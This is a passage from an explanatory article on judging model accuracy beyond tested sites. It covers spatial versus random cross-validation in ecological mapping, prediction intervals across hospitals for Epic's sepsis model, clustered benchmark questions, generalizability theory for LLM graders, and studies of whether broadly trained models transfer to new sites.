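A model given only each square's latitude and longitude did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues also found that they could predict a square's coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables to within about 25 km. The model could therefore use those variables to work out roughly where a square was and assign it the biomass of nearby training squares. The pneumonia networks in the previous section similarly used information about the hospital to predict disease.

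Other published maps may have the same weakness. One study of soil worms reported an R² of 0.86 for a model with 73 predictors. Ploton and colleagues used the same data and reached 0.80 with coordinates alone. They argue that test squares within the range of autocorrelation are "pseudoreplicates" of the training data, and that every large mapping study should account for distance when testing its model.

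### Random samples of the mapped area

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, disagree. They start from what a map's accuracy is. If a map has N squares, its typical error is

RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σ (predicted value − true value)²]

where the sum runs over every square. Distance from the training data does not appear in the definition. Nobody can visit all N squares, but researchers can draw some at random, giving every square a known chance of selection above zero, and measure the truth there. This is a probability sample. Averaged over many possible draws, the mean squared error in a simple random sample equals the mean squared error of the whole map, and standard theory gives a confidence interval.

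Some of the sampled squares will lie next to training squares, as they should, because the sample includes such squares in proportion to their share of the map. Drawing the squares at random provides the independence that matters, so researchers don't need to set a minimum distance or make assumptions about autocorrelation. A spatial split, by contrast, tests the model only at a distance from its training data and leaves out the easier parts of the map.

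Random and spatial splits can both misestimate a model's error across a map that includes areas near and far from field plots. Suppose the error is 50 tonnes per hectare near the plots and 80 far from them. If the plots sit in tight clusters, a random split tests the model only near plots and gives an error of about 50, while a spatial split tests it only far away and gives about 80.

| Share of the map near plots | Random split | Spatial split | True error |
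|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 80 | 57 |
| 20% | 50 | 80 | 75 |

The two splits give the same results for both maps, although the maps differ greatly in accuracy. A probability sample would put accuracy at about 57 for the first map and 75 for the second.

Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument in a simulation. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area. They repeatedly drew 500 training squares, trained a random forest, and compared several estimates of its error with the real one. The estimate from a probability sample was right on average and varied little. Random cross-validation was nearly right when the training squares were spread over the area, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods, copied from Ploton and colleagues with a 350 km exclusion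 radius, overestimated the error in every case.

This is a strong argument against treating the score from a spatial split as a map's accuracy. But it does not justify the 0.53 in central Africa, because the plots there were heavily clustered, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random splits too optimistic in that case. The 0.14 is not the accuracy of the whole map either. Ploton and colleagues mapped how the expected R² fell with distance from the nearest plot, which is more informative than either number.

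### Matching the test to the target population

The two groups were largely answering different questions. Ploton and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could predict biomass in forest far from any plot, while Wadoux and colleagues wanted the average error over every square of a particular map. A test that suits one question can mislead about the other. If researchers need estimates only for gaps between closely spaced plots, even a random split may be fair.

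By 2026, both sides of the argument accepted that a probability sample is best where researchers can get one. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose a substitute for cases where no such sample is available. They measure the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point, then divide the data so that the distances between test and training points follow a similar distribution. The result resembles a random split when most of the map is close to training points and a spatial split when much of it is far away.

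Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon simulation with two extra arrangements of training data. Their matched split, a method they had helped develop, gave reliable estimates when the training squares were random, moderately clustered or strongly clustered. They report that it was too optimistic when all the training squares came from one area and the model had to map another. This happened because rearranging data from one area cannot reproduce the conditions of a different one.

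A probability sample requires a list or map of the whole target population and the true value at each selected place. For a forest, collecting those values means sending people to remote spots. A developer of a general-purpose model can draw a comparable sample from production traffic, but only after people have started using a model.

### The area of applicability

In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables and the challenge of assessing them*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) doubt that anyone will ever collect a random sample of the world's soils or worms. The global maps they examined used measurements from earlier projects, mostly taken in Europe and North America and tightly clustered even there. If all the data come from one cluster, no way of splitting them can show how the model performs far away. Having a few clusters is only slightly better, because the model can then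 be tested far from its training data, but only in very few independent cases.

They conclude that researchers can assess a map only where conditions resemble the training data, and that the rest should be shown in grey. They call the assessable part the area of applicability. To find it, researchers compare predictor values, such as rainfall and temperature, at each place on the map with those in the training data, and exclude places that differ too much.

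The cut-off for the area of applicability can be based on how much the test data differed from the training data during cross-validation, which ties the score to the area it covers. Randomly splitting clustered data produces test cases that closely resemble the training data, so the score is high but applies only to a small area. A spatial split gives a lower score that applies to more of the map. In the Amazon simulation, cross-validation came closer to the true error when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only places inside the area of applicability.

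The method can compare only the variables that the model uses. Suppose two forests have the same rainfall, temperature and satellite readings, but one was heavily logged decades ago. If the model does not use logging history, the logged forest may fall inside the area of applicability even though the model's predictions there are badly wrong. Evaluators therefore have good reason to withhold a claim about accuracy for places outside the area, but they cannot assume that the claim holds everywhere inside it.

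Even inside the area, one global score may be of little use to someone planning for a single region. Meyer and Pebesma want mapmakers to also publish local error estimates. Otherwise, errors can spread unnoticed from one map to another. For example, several global maps used a global soil map as an input, and that soil map was itself made using a modelled climate map.

### One camera over time

Many camera-trap users have no plans to move their cameras. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ecologists mainly want a model to stay accurate at their own site, while computer scientists have focused on accuracy at new sites. They collected images from 546 fixed cameras, each with at least six months of data, and divided each camera's record into periods of about 30 days.

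Broad training did not remove differences in accuracy between sites. Without local training, BioCLIP 2, which can name more than 800,000 species, was over 90% accurate at 161 cameras but only 50% to 80% accurate at another 162. An earlier paper, *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), found that broadly pretrained models were about as good as the best conventionally trained ones at both seen and new locations.

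The obvious remedy is to train the model further on images from the camera where it will be used. Jeon and colleagues tried this at 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. After each period, they updated the model on all the labelled images so far and tested it on images from the next period.

| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary further training on past images | 53.2% |
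| Improved further training on past images | 82.2% |
| Improved further training on images from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary training on local images made the model much worse. The improved method, which changes fewer of the model's parameters and corrects for uneven numbers of images per species, made it better. No user could achieve the benchmark in the last row, because it requires labelled images from the future. The gap of about eight points below it roughly measures how much the sites changed, though the benchmark model also had more images to learn from.

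Plants grow, the light changes, and animals migrate, so next month's images can differ from everything the camera has recorded. Change over time was not the only difficulty, because even with training images from every period, ordinary further training left the model worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. At a typical camera, two species account for about 71% of the images, which leaves few examples of the others.

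A good local test result can therefore go out of date even at the same site. Jeon and colleagues tried simple methods for telling when a model needs an update, using its confidence and the appearance of new images, but these did no better than guessing. Confidence was also only moderately related to accuracy across cameras, so an ecologist would still need to label some images to decide whether the model was good enough for a new site.

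Users at different sites may also need different answers. In Britain, conservationists protect native red squirrels and control invasive grey ones, but DeepFaune, a European model, labels both "squirrel". Fergus trained a version on British animals and compared it with two general models. With the detailed British labels, the local version was 88.8% accurate and the general models 56.5% and 59.0%. With DeepFaune's broader labels, the latest general DeepFaune model scored 91.4% and the local version 88.8%. That difference was not statistically significant when Fergus allowed for variation between the volunteers who supplied the images.

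Fergus also checked for near-copies before running the comparison. Of 21,640 candidate test images, 1,039 were already in the training archive. He removed every burst that contained one, leaving 20,212 images. He then repeated the test on 1,850 images from the 26 volunteers who had no images in the archive. On this smaller set, using the broader labels, the latest general DeepFaune model and two British versions all scored between 89.9% and 90.6%, with no significant difference between them.

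## What results from a few sites can say about the next one

Most hospitals that consider buying a model were not among the sites that tested it. The obvious guess for how the model will perform at such a hospital is its average performance across the tested sites, but the hospital also needs to know how far off that guess could be. Studies often publish a margin of error for the average, which is much narrower than the margin for one new hospital.

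Statisticians separate the two margins with a random-effects model, which splits each site's result into three parts:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the result measured at site *i*, such as an AUROC, and μ is the average over all sites. The site effect uᵢ is the gap between the model's true performance at that site and the average. The sampling error eᵢ arises because each site tests the model on a limited number of patients. The standard deviation of the site effects, written τ (tau), measures how much the model's true performance varies between sites. Testing more patients at a site reduces its sampling error but leaves τ unchanged.

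With results from *k* sites, researchers can calculate two intervals:

- Confidence interval for the mean: μ̂ ± t × SE
- Prediction interval for a new site: μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The estimated mean is μ̂, and SE is its standard error, about τ/√k when every site has tested many patients. The multiplier t is close to 2 for a 95% interval and larger when there are few sites. The confidence interval probably contains the average over all sites, and the prediction interval the result at the next site.

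### Eleven results for Epic's first sepsis model

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, by Patel, Crusco and colleagues, gathered eleven external validation results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients.

| Hospital | Patients | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 study | 38,455 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
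| Michigan, 2024 study | 77,582 | 4.9% | 0.62 |
| Network hospital A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The plain average of the eleven AUROCs is 0.648 and their standard deviation is 0.0629. The sampling error at each hospital is below 0.01, so almost all of that spread reflects real differences, which Patel and colleagues put at 99.7% of the variation. The standard deviation therefore approximates τ, and the standard error of the mean is 0.0629 ÷ √11 = 0.0190. For eleven results, t is 2.228.

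- Confidence interval: 0.648 ± 2.228 × 0.0190, or 0.61 to 0.69
- Prediction interval: 0.648 ± 2.228 × √(0.0629² + 0.0190²), or 0.50 to 0.79

A twelfth hospital could plausibly find that the model is no better than guessing, or that it ranks patients fairly well. The huge number of patients hardly helps. If all the hospitals had the same true AUROC, these data would pin it down to within a few thousandths, but they plainly do not. (Meta-analysts often use a slightly larger t, which moves the upper end to 0.80.)

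Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from tests at three sites, and all eleven outside results are lower. The prediction interval overlaps Epic's range, but under this model a new hospital has only about a 6% chance of reaching even 0.76.

A developer's average can also be right but of little use to a hospital. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for another Epic model, which predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate. That was almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites, but the individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

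The eleven sepsis results are not independent. Nine come from one study of hospitals in a single network, and the other two come from the same university hospital in Michigan. Merging the two Michigan results barely changes the prediction interval, which becomes 0.49 to 0.81. The network is a bigger problem because its hospitals may share software settings and working habits, so hospitals elsewhere could differ from one another more than these nine do. The data cover only two organisations, which is too few to estimate how much more.

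### What more sites would add

Suppose the average and spread stayed the same while the number of tested hospitals changed.

| Hospitals tested | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for the next hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.65 exactly | 0.52 to 0.77 |

Going from five hospitals to eleven is worthwhile, but adding more beyond 30 barely narrows the prediction interval. The interval cannot become narrower than the range covering the middle 95% of hospitals, which extends about 1.96 × τ on either side of the mean, where τ is the standard deviation between hospitals.

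Researchers can narrow the margin further only by explaining why hospitals differ. If known features of a hospital accounted for half of the variance between sites, the smallest possible margin would fall from ±0.12 to ±0.09. If they accounted for three quarters, it would fall to ±0.06.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across the nine network hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A straight line fitted to the nine sepsis rates and AUROCs in the table accounts for about 64% of the variance in AUROC. For a new hospital with a typical sepsis rate, it narrows the margin on the predicted AUROC from about ±0.17 to ±0.11.

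That result is fragile because it depends almost entirely on Hospitals A and B, which have sepsis rates of about 12%. Among the other seven hospitals, the sepsis rate accounts for only about 4% of the variance. The same line predicts AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.70 for the two Michigan studies, where the actual values were 0.63 and 0.62. Both errors are within the margin, so the Michigan results do not refute the explanation, but they give little reason to trust it. An explanation for site differences needs to be tested at new sites, just as the model does.

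### Models with only one or two outside tests

Eleven results is a lot by medical standards. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) examined 469 models for heart and circulatory disease with 1,603 external validations between them. About half of the models had only one.

A single result cannot show how much sites differ, so standard methods set τ to zero and the prediction interval shrinks to the confidence interval. Van Leeuwen and colleagues illustrate the danger with CRUSADE, a risk score for heart patients. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more validations, the average was 0.69 and the prediction interval ran from 0.50 to 0.89. The first interval was far too narrow to serve as a forecast for other hospitals.

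Van Leeuwen and colleagues borrow τ from similar models. It averaged about 0.055 across the 469 models. CRUSADE's first result had a standard error of about 0.026, so the margin for a new site becomes 1.96 × √(0.026² + 0.055²), or about ±0.12. The resulting range, 0.70 to 0.94, is wider than the original interval. Because it is still centred too high, they also tried pulling each estimate towards the average for all models, 0.73. This improved predictions most when there was only one earlier result.

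They tested these methods by predicting each model's next published result from its earlier ones. With fewer than five earlier results, the standard intervals missed the next result far more than 5% of the time, while those with a borrowed τ missed it close to 5% of the time. A developer of general-purpose models could do the same with the spread of earlier models' scores across many kinds of work, but would have to assume that the new model's scores vary about as much as the old ones' did.

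### Benchmark questions that come in groups

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, because their questions often come in groups. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) used scores from Anthropic models to compare the usual standard error, which treats every question as independent, with one that allows for the groups.

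| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error (points) | Allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Adjusting for the grouping of questions triples the standard error on DROP. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. The adjustment is small for RACE-H, so grouping does not always matter much.

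Passages are small groups, but someone deciding where to use a model may care about differences between domains, such as law and medicine. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions in each of five domains, and the model scores 82%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 68%, for an average of 75%. If the developer treats all 5,000 questions as independent, the 95% margin for the average is ±1.2 points. If the developer treats the domains as sites, the margin for the average is ±7.6 points, and the margin for a sixth domain is about ±18 points, or roughly 57% to 93%. Asking ten times as many questions in the same five domains would barely change the last two margins.

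Survey statisticians measure the cost of grouping with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. In the example, ρ is only about 0.019, but with 1,000 questions per domain the design effect is about 20, so the 5,000 questions estimate the average about as precisely as 250 independent ones would. The developer has only five observations, one per domain, for judging how much domains differ.

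Miller's adjustment needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50, below which the adjusted standard errors tend to be too small. For small or grouped benchmarks, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that gives each task its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the overall average. This model has the same structure as the random-effects model for hospitals.

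*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also include uncertainty about which questions were chosen for the test. Neither measures how a model will perform in a domain that the benchmark left out.

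### Splitting variation by task, prompt and grader

A model's score varies with the wording of the prompt and the grader, which is often another language model, as well as with the domain. The same model can also answer differently when asked twice. Researchers have long used generalizability theory in language testing to estimate how much variation each source contributes. This first step is called a G-study. The second, the D-study, uses those estimates to calculate how many tasks, prompts or graders a future test needs.

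*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method with simulated data in which language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English. Three models each grade every text five times with each of four versions of the instructions. When one model repeats its grading with the same instructions, the agreement between its scores is about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Most studies would call the grading reliable on this evidence alone.

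The G-study divides the variance as follows. Real differences between texts contribute 1.089. Disagreement between the grading models over which texts are better contributes 0.154, the equivalent disagreement between prompts 0.052, their three-way interaction 0.072, and variation between repeated runs 0.108. If a researcher uses one model, one prompt and one run, the share of variance that reflects real differences between texts is

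1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

Five runs divide only the last term by five, which raises the result to 0.78. Four gradings spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances to illustrate the method, so they are not estimates for real graders. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of real models, found that the choice between three prompting styles mattered little compared with other sources of variation. An evaluator has to measure these sources for each kind of test.

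The method also requires evaluators to decide what their results should cover. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the writing tasks as a sample from many possible ones, but it treats the two task types as fixed because every version of the exam will include both. Its results therefore apply to new tasks of those types but not to a third type. Similarly, a company that will only sell a model to eleven hospitals doesn't need a prediction interval for a twelfth.

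A D-study shows how the developer in the earlier example could have spent 5,000 questions better. If domains differ as much as the five scores suggest, the margins would be:

| Design | Margin for the average | Margin for the next domain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 domains, 1,000 questions each | ±7.6 points | ±18 points |
| 50 domains, 100 questions each | ±2.1 points | ±12 points |

Generalizability theory cannot detect a mistake that all the graders share. Kishore built one into the simulation by making every grading model favour longer texts. The method counted this bias as a real difference between texts, which made the scores look more reliable. Only a comparison with human graders revealed the bias.

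### Is the next site like the tested ones?

All these intervals depend on the next site coming from the same population as the tested ones. Statisticians call such sites exchangeable, which roughly means that before seeing any results, nobody would have reason to expect the untested site to do better or worse than the others. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* therefore offers the prediction formula for a "new but similar study". The formula also requires site effects to follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with eleven hospitals.

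Drawing sites at random from a complete list, as mapmakers ideally do with squares of forest, would justify the assumption. But hospitals usually enter these studies because they have researchers and suitable data. Patel and colleagues also warn that studies with disappointing results may be less likely to be published, which would make the pooled figures too high. Benchmark writers likewise tend to pick domains where answers are easy to score, and models may do worse where answers are hard to score.

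Epic's own figures suggest that the assumption of exchangeability can fail badly. If its range of 0.76 to 0.83 means that all three of its test sites scored at least 0.76, then those sites scored higher than all eleven outside results. The chance of that would be 1 in 364 if the fourteen results were exchangeable. Something about the sites, the patients or the way Epic tested the model was probably different. A prediction interval calculated from Epic's three sites would not have corrected for that difference, even if the arithmetic were right.

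The interval from the eleven outside results has problems too. Wong and colleagues ran the first version silently alongside the second at their four health systems, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The highest value is well above the interval's upper limit of 0.79. Different sepsis definitions or exclusion rules may explain this, but a hospital reading the published interval could not tell whether its own test would differ in the same way.

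### A proposed guarantee for unseen tasks

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that developers should judge language models by their performance across many tasks rather than by tests of a supposed general intelligence. It claims that testing on several tasks gives "stronger guarantees about future performance on unseen but related tasks", and offers a mathematical proof. If the proof worked as stated, a broad benchmark might greatly reduce the need for separate tests in new domains.

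In their setup, an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a fixed distribution and asks m questions in each. The evaluator wants the model's average performance over the whole distribution. Dhar and colleagues first show that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most about

1/√m + 1/√n

The first term comes from the limited number of questions per task, and the second from the limited number of tasks. The final formula, however, replaces this sum with 1/√(nm). With five tasks and 1,000 questions in each, the sum is about 0.48 and the final formula gives 0.014. These numbers compare how fast the bounds shrink and are not errors in percentage points. As the number of questions grows, the final formula approaches zero, even though the evaluator has still seen only five tasks.

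The random-effects model shows what went wrong. If σ² is the variance between questions within a task, the variance of the estimated average is

τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

The final formula keeps only the second term, so it is correct only if the model performs equally well on every task. Both terms have n in the denominator, so testing on n tasks instead of one still reduces the standard error by a factor of √n. That is a reason to add tasks, but not a reason to trust a large number of questions from a few tasks.

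Even a corrected proof would cover only the average over all tasks, and the result on the next task can differ from that average by as much as results usually vary between tasks. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models with the same average can behave very differently if one fails on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. They want evaluators to report how success changes with difficulty, which would help a user who knows how difficult their task is.

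The proof also assumes exchangeability, since it draws the tested and future tasks from the same distribution. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with engineers who build robots to play sports. One engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another prepares a robot for all three sports, and it succeeds at polo. The example shows the value of broad preparation, but it doesn't test the broadly prepared robot on a sport its engineer had not anticipated.

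## Experiments on whether broad training removes site differences

Many of the models that did badly at new sites had been trained on data from one hospital, one region or a few cameras. A large language model is trained on text from a huge range of places, so its training data may already include most of the variation that caused the older models to fail. It also wasn't built around one hospital's records, so it has had less chance to learn that hospital's quirks. If its score does drop at a new site, a rival model's score may drop just as much, in which case the developer's tests would still identify the better model.

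The study of billing codes at 44 institutions gives this argument some support, because pooling the data raised accuracy at unfamiliar institutions by about 13 percentage points. But those models were trained on the same task at every institution. A general-purpose model's training data may include a lot of medical text but no examples of a particular hospital's task, so testing the argument requires evaluating such models at more than one site.

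### Clinical notes from different hospitals

Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, found that performance fell only slightly at a new hospital. They fine-tuned Mistral-24B, a general language model, to find six conditions, including diabetes and high blood pressure, in notes from a sleep clinic in Bern, then ran it unchanged on discharge summaries from an American hospital. Its macro F1, the average F1 over conditions, fell from 0.92 to 0.88, mainly because it missed more of the conditions that patients had.

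That is a good result, given that the language, the patients and the type of document all changed. But the comparison is rough. Each test used only 250 notes, and doctors labelled the Bern notes, while the American labels came from billing codes. A code can record a condition that the summary never mentions, and the model is then marked wrong for missing it. Some of the four-point drop may therefore come from the codes.

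In a study of patients with implanted nerve stimulators, which treat epilepsy and depression, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026, *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*) fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes to find 13 symptoms in five collections of clinical notes. The collection a note came from had no significant effect on the scores by itself, which they take as support for generalisation. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the collection's effect depended significantly on how distinctive the vocabulary for each symptom was.

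Scores were also lower on notes from ordinary surgical patients than on notes from patients with stimulators. The largest model detected every mention of suicidal thoughts in the stimulator notes but only 80% in the surgical notes. The test set had just 29 patients, six of them surgical, so a real difference between collections could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Both tested collections had also supplied training notes, so neither was strictly a new site.

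*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 language models on 380 notes, about half from the NIH Clinical Center and half from a hospital in Boston. None of the models had been fine-tuned on either hospital's notes. Each model was asked whether each of 29 conditions was present in each note. Among the models with downloadable weights, precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) did not differ significantly between the hospitals. That finding does not extend to recall (the share of real cases the models found), and the main results pool the two hospitals.

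Performance varied widely by condition. The Llama models averaged an F1 of about 77% for high blood pressure and 12% for drug abuse, although only nine patients had the latter. A model with a good overall score could still perform poorly on the condition a hospital cares about.

Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that the Boston notes belong to a public research dataset, so some of the models may have trained on them. Deng and colleagues took their American notes from the same hospital database. The developers of a tumour model know which hospitals supplied its data, but an outsider testing a general-purpose model often can't tell whether its training data included a supposedly new site.

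### Patient enquiries on another platform

Xu, Liu and colleagues found that broad training gave much less protection in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (2026). They sorted patients' messages to a Chinese hospital's online service into eight types, such as requests for a repeat prescription or for help reading a test result. They fine-tuned MacBERT, a small language model, on the hospital's messages and compared it with two larger models that received no training or examples for the task. Then they tested all three on 497 messages from a national platform.

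| Model | Weighted F1 at the hospital | Weighted F1 on the national platform |
|---|---|---|
| MacBERT (0.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned) | 0.680 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (7 billion parameters, medical) | 0.595 | 0.390 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.190 for HuatuoGPT-II on the national platform, but the confidence interval of 0.349 to 0.431 fits the 0.390 in the table.)

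The two larger models lost about 20 points each, twice as much as the smaller MacBERT. Xu and colleagues conclude that models without task-specific training are brittle when the setting changes. But the two larger models had not trained on the hospital's labelled messages, so they had not adapted to the hospital, and in that sense both sites were new to them. The eight types also came from the hospital's own messages and may suit the platform's patients less well, since more of those patients were making a first enquiry. Unlike the larger models, MacBERT could learn from thousands of examples how the annotators used each type.

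Whatever the cause, a developer who tested Qwen on the hospital's messages would have greatly overestimated its score on the platform. A model that isn't overfitted to one site can still perform much better at some sites than at others.

### Clean photos and camera traps

*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognised animals in clear photographs and in camera-trap images. It tested four small general models that accept both pictures and text, along with BioCLIP, a specialist model trained on biological images. The clear photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife pictures. The models chose from a list of 96 species.

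| Model | Clear photos | Camera traps | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% | 39% |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% | 40% |
| BioCLIP | 89.0% | 71.0% | 20% |

The general models lost between 9.6 and 26.6 percentage points across two sets of images and two ways of asking the question. BioCLIP lost 18.0 points and the best general model lost 22.3, a difference that Zhou and colleagues found was not statistically significant. They argue that animals that are blurred, dark or partly out of frame are harder for any model. Losses were similar when the models only had to name the right genus or family, which fits that explanation.

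However, the general models did worse in relative terms. BioCLIP lost about a fifth of its correct answers, and three of the four general models lost about two fifths. Some of those losses may have little to do with recognising animals, because the smallest Qwen model gave no usable answer to 48.7% of the camera-trap questions, and these counted as wrong.

The experiment compares kinds of picture and does not test familiar cameras against new ones. It is closer to the phone photos of X-rays in *CheXternal* than to a move to another hospital. For a developer who had tested only on clear photographs, the practical effect would be the same as that of such a move.

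### Satellite foundation models

Satellite models can be tested in many more places. NASA and IBM trained Prithvi-EO-2.0, a foundation model, on more than 4.2 million image tiles from around the world, then fine-tuned it to map floods. In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested the fine-tuned model on 19 floods across six continents, none of which overlapped with its flood training data in place or time.

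The score for each of the model's maps was its overlap with a reference map, which is the area shown as flooded on both maps divided by the area shown as flooded on either. Overlap averaged 0.46, but ranged from 0.13 for a flood in Myanmar to 0.79 for one in Libya. It also varied with ground cover, at 0.52 on cropland and about 0.04 among trees or buildings. Plain accuracy averaged 90%, but dry land inflates that figure, as empty images did for the camera traps.

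Part of the error came from the reference maps. When scored against a map that counts only temporary floodwater, the model found 90% of the flooding on average, but only 49% of the area it marked was flooded. When scored against a map that also counts permanent rivers and lakes, it found 60% of the water, and 75% of the area it marked was water. Kolluru and colleagues did not compare these floods with floods in familiar places, so the study measures how much accuracy varies between new places but not how much it drops from familiar places to new ones.

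Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, found a similar spread in crop maps. SpectralGPT, one of three foundation models they fine-tuned, had an average overlap for crops of 26% in North Carolina and 7% in California. In each state, they trained it in one area and tested it in another. They ran each model only once, and because they never tested it on land from the training area, California's crops may just be harder to map.

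Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026), in *When Local Gains Fail to Transfer*, studied which land burned in four wildfires in Greece and Spain, using only satellite data from the year before each fire. Two global foundation models, TESSERA and AlphaEarth, had turned a year of satellite data for each ten-metre square into a list of numbers called an embedding. Stark and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these embeddings, which they left unchanged, and compared it with a classifier that used ordinary satellite measures of vegetation and moisture.

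The researchers tested within a fire using a spatial split with five-kilometre blocks, and tested in a new place by training on the other three fires.

| Input to the classifier | Mean AUROC within the fire | Mean AUROC after training on other fires |
|---|---|---|
| TESSERA | 0.865 | 0.690 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.854 | 0.707 |
| Vegetation and moisture measures | 0.765 | 0.711 |

The TESSERA embeddings were clearly better than the simpler measures within a fire, but they lost that advantage at a new fire. They still contained the useful information, since a classifier using them again beat one using the simpler measures at every fire once it had labels for just eight local blocks. Adding 59,000 labelled squares from the other fires to those eight blocks made the TESSERA classifier worse.

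The rule connecting the embeddings to fire did not carry over from one fire to another. A simple classifier gives each number in the embedding a weight, and the weights learned at one fire had little in common with those learned at the others. A company that builds its own classifier on a broadly trained model could have the same problem, because the classifier learns only from the company's examples, however much data the underlying model was trained on.

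Stark and colleagues also tested one pair of fires near Athens, 12 kilometres and a year apart. A TESSERA classifier trained on the 2023 fire scored 0.772 on the 2024 fire, only 0.04 below one trained on the 2024 fire. Training on the later fire and testing on the earlier one lost 0.29, so the first result is weak evidence that the rule lasts over time within a region. Training on the four distant fires together gave 0.765 on the 2024 fire, almost as good as training on the nearby 2023 fire. One pair of fires is too little evidence to show whether time matters less than place.

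### Larger and newer models

Most of the large losses come from small models. Xu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested general models with at most eight billion parameters, and Prithvi has about 600 million. The clinical-note studies used some larger models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but these are all well behind the best models of late 2026.

Larger models tended to score higher. Among the downloadable models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, precision rose strongly with size. But higher scores did not always come with smaller differences between sites. Qwen3-VL 8B beat the 2B version on both clear photos and camera traps, yet its relative loss from one to the other was about the same. Zhou and colleagues chose small models because a camera in a forest may have no internet connection, and they leave open whether models above 32 billion parameters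 would behave differently.

A convincing test would give current frontier models the same task at many sites, with the same labelling rules at each and data too recent or private to have been used in training. It would also measure how hard the cases at each site are, for example by the performance of human experts or a locally trained model. None of the experiments above meets all of these conditions, so they don't show how much a frontier model's results would vary between hospitals or regions.

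### Choosing the better model and predicting its score

A developer might accept some uncertainty about scores if tests still showed which model was better. The classic evidence that they can comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple statistical methods to the best neural networks of the time, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy after a distribution shift.

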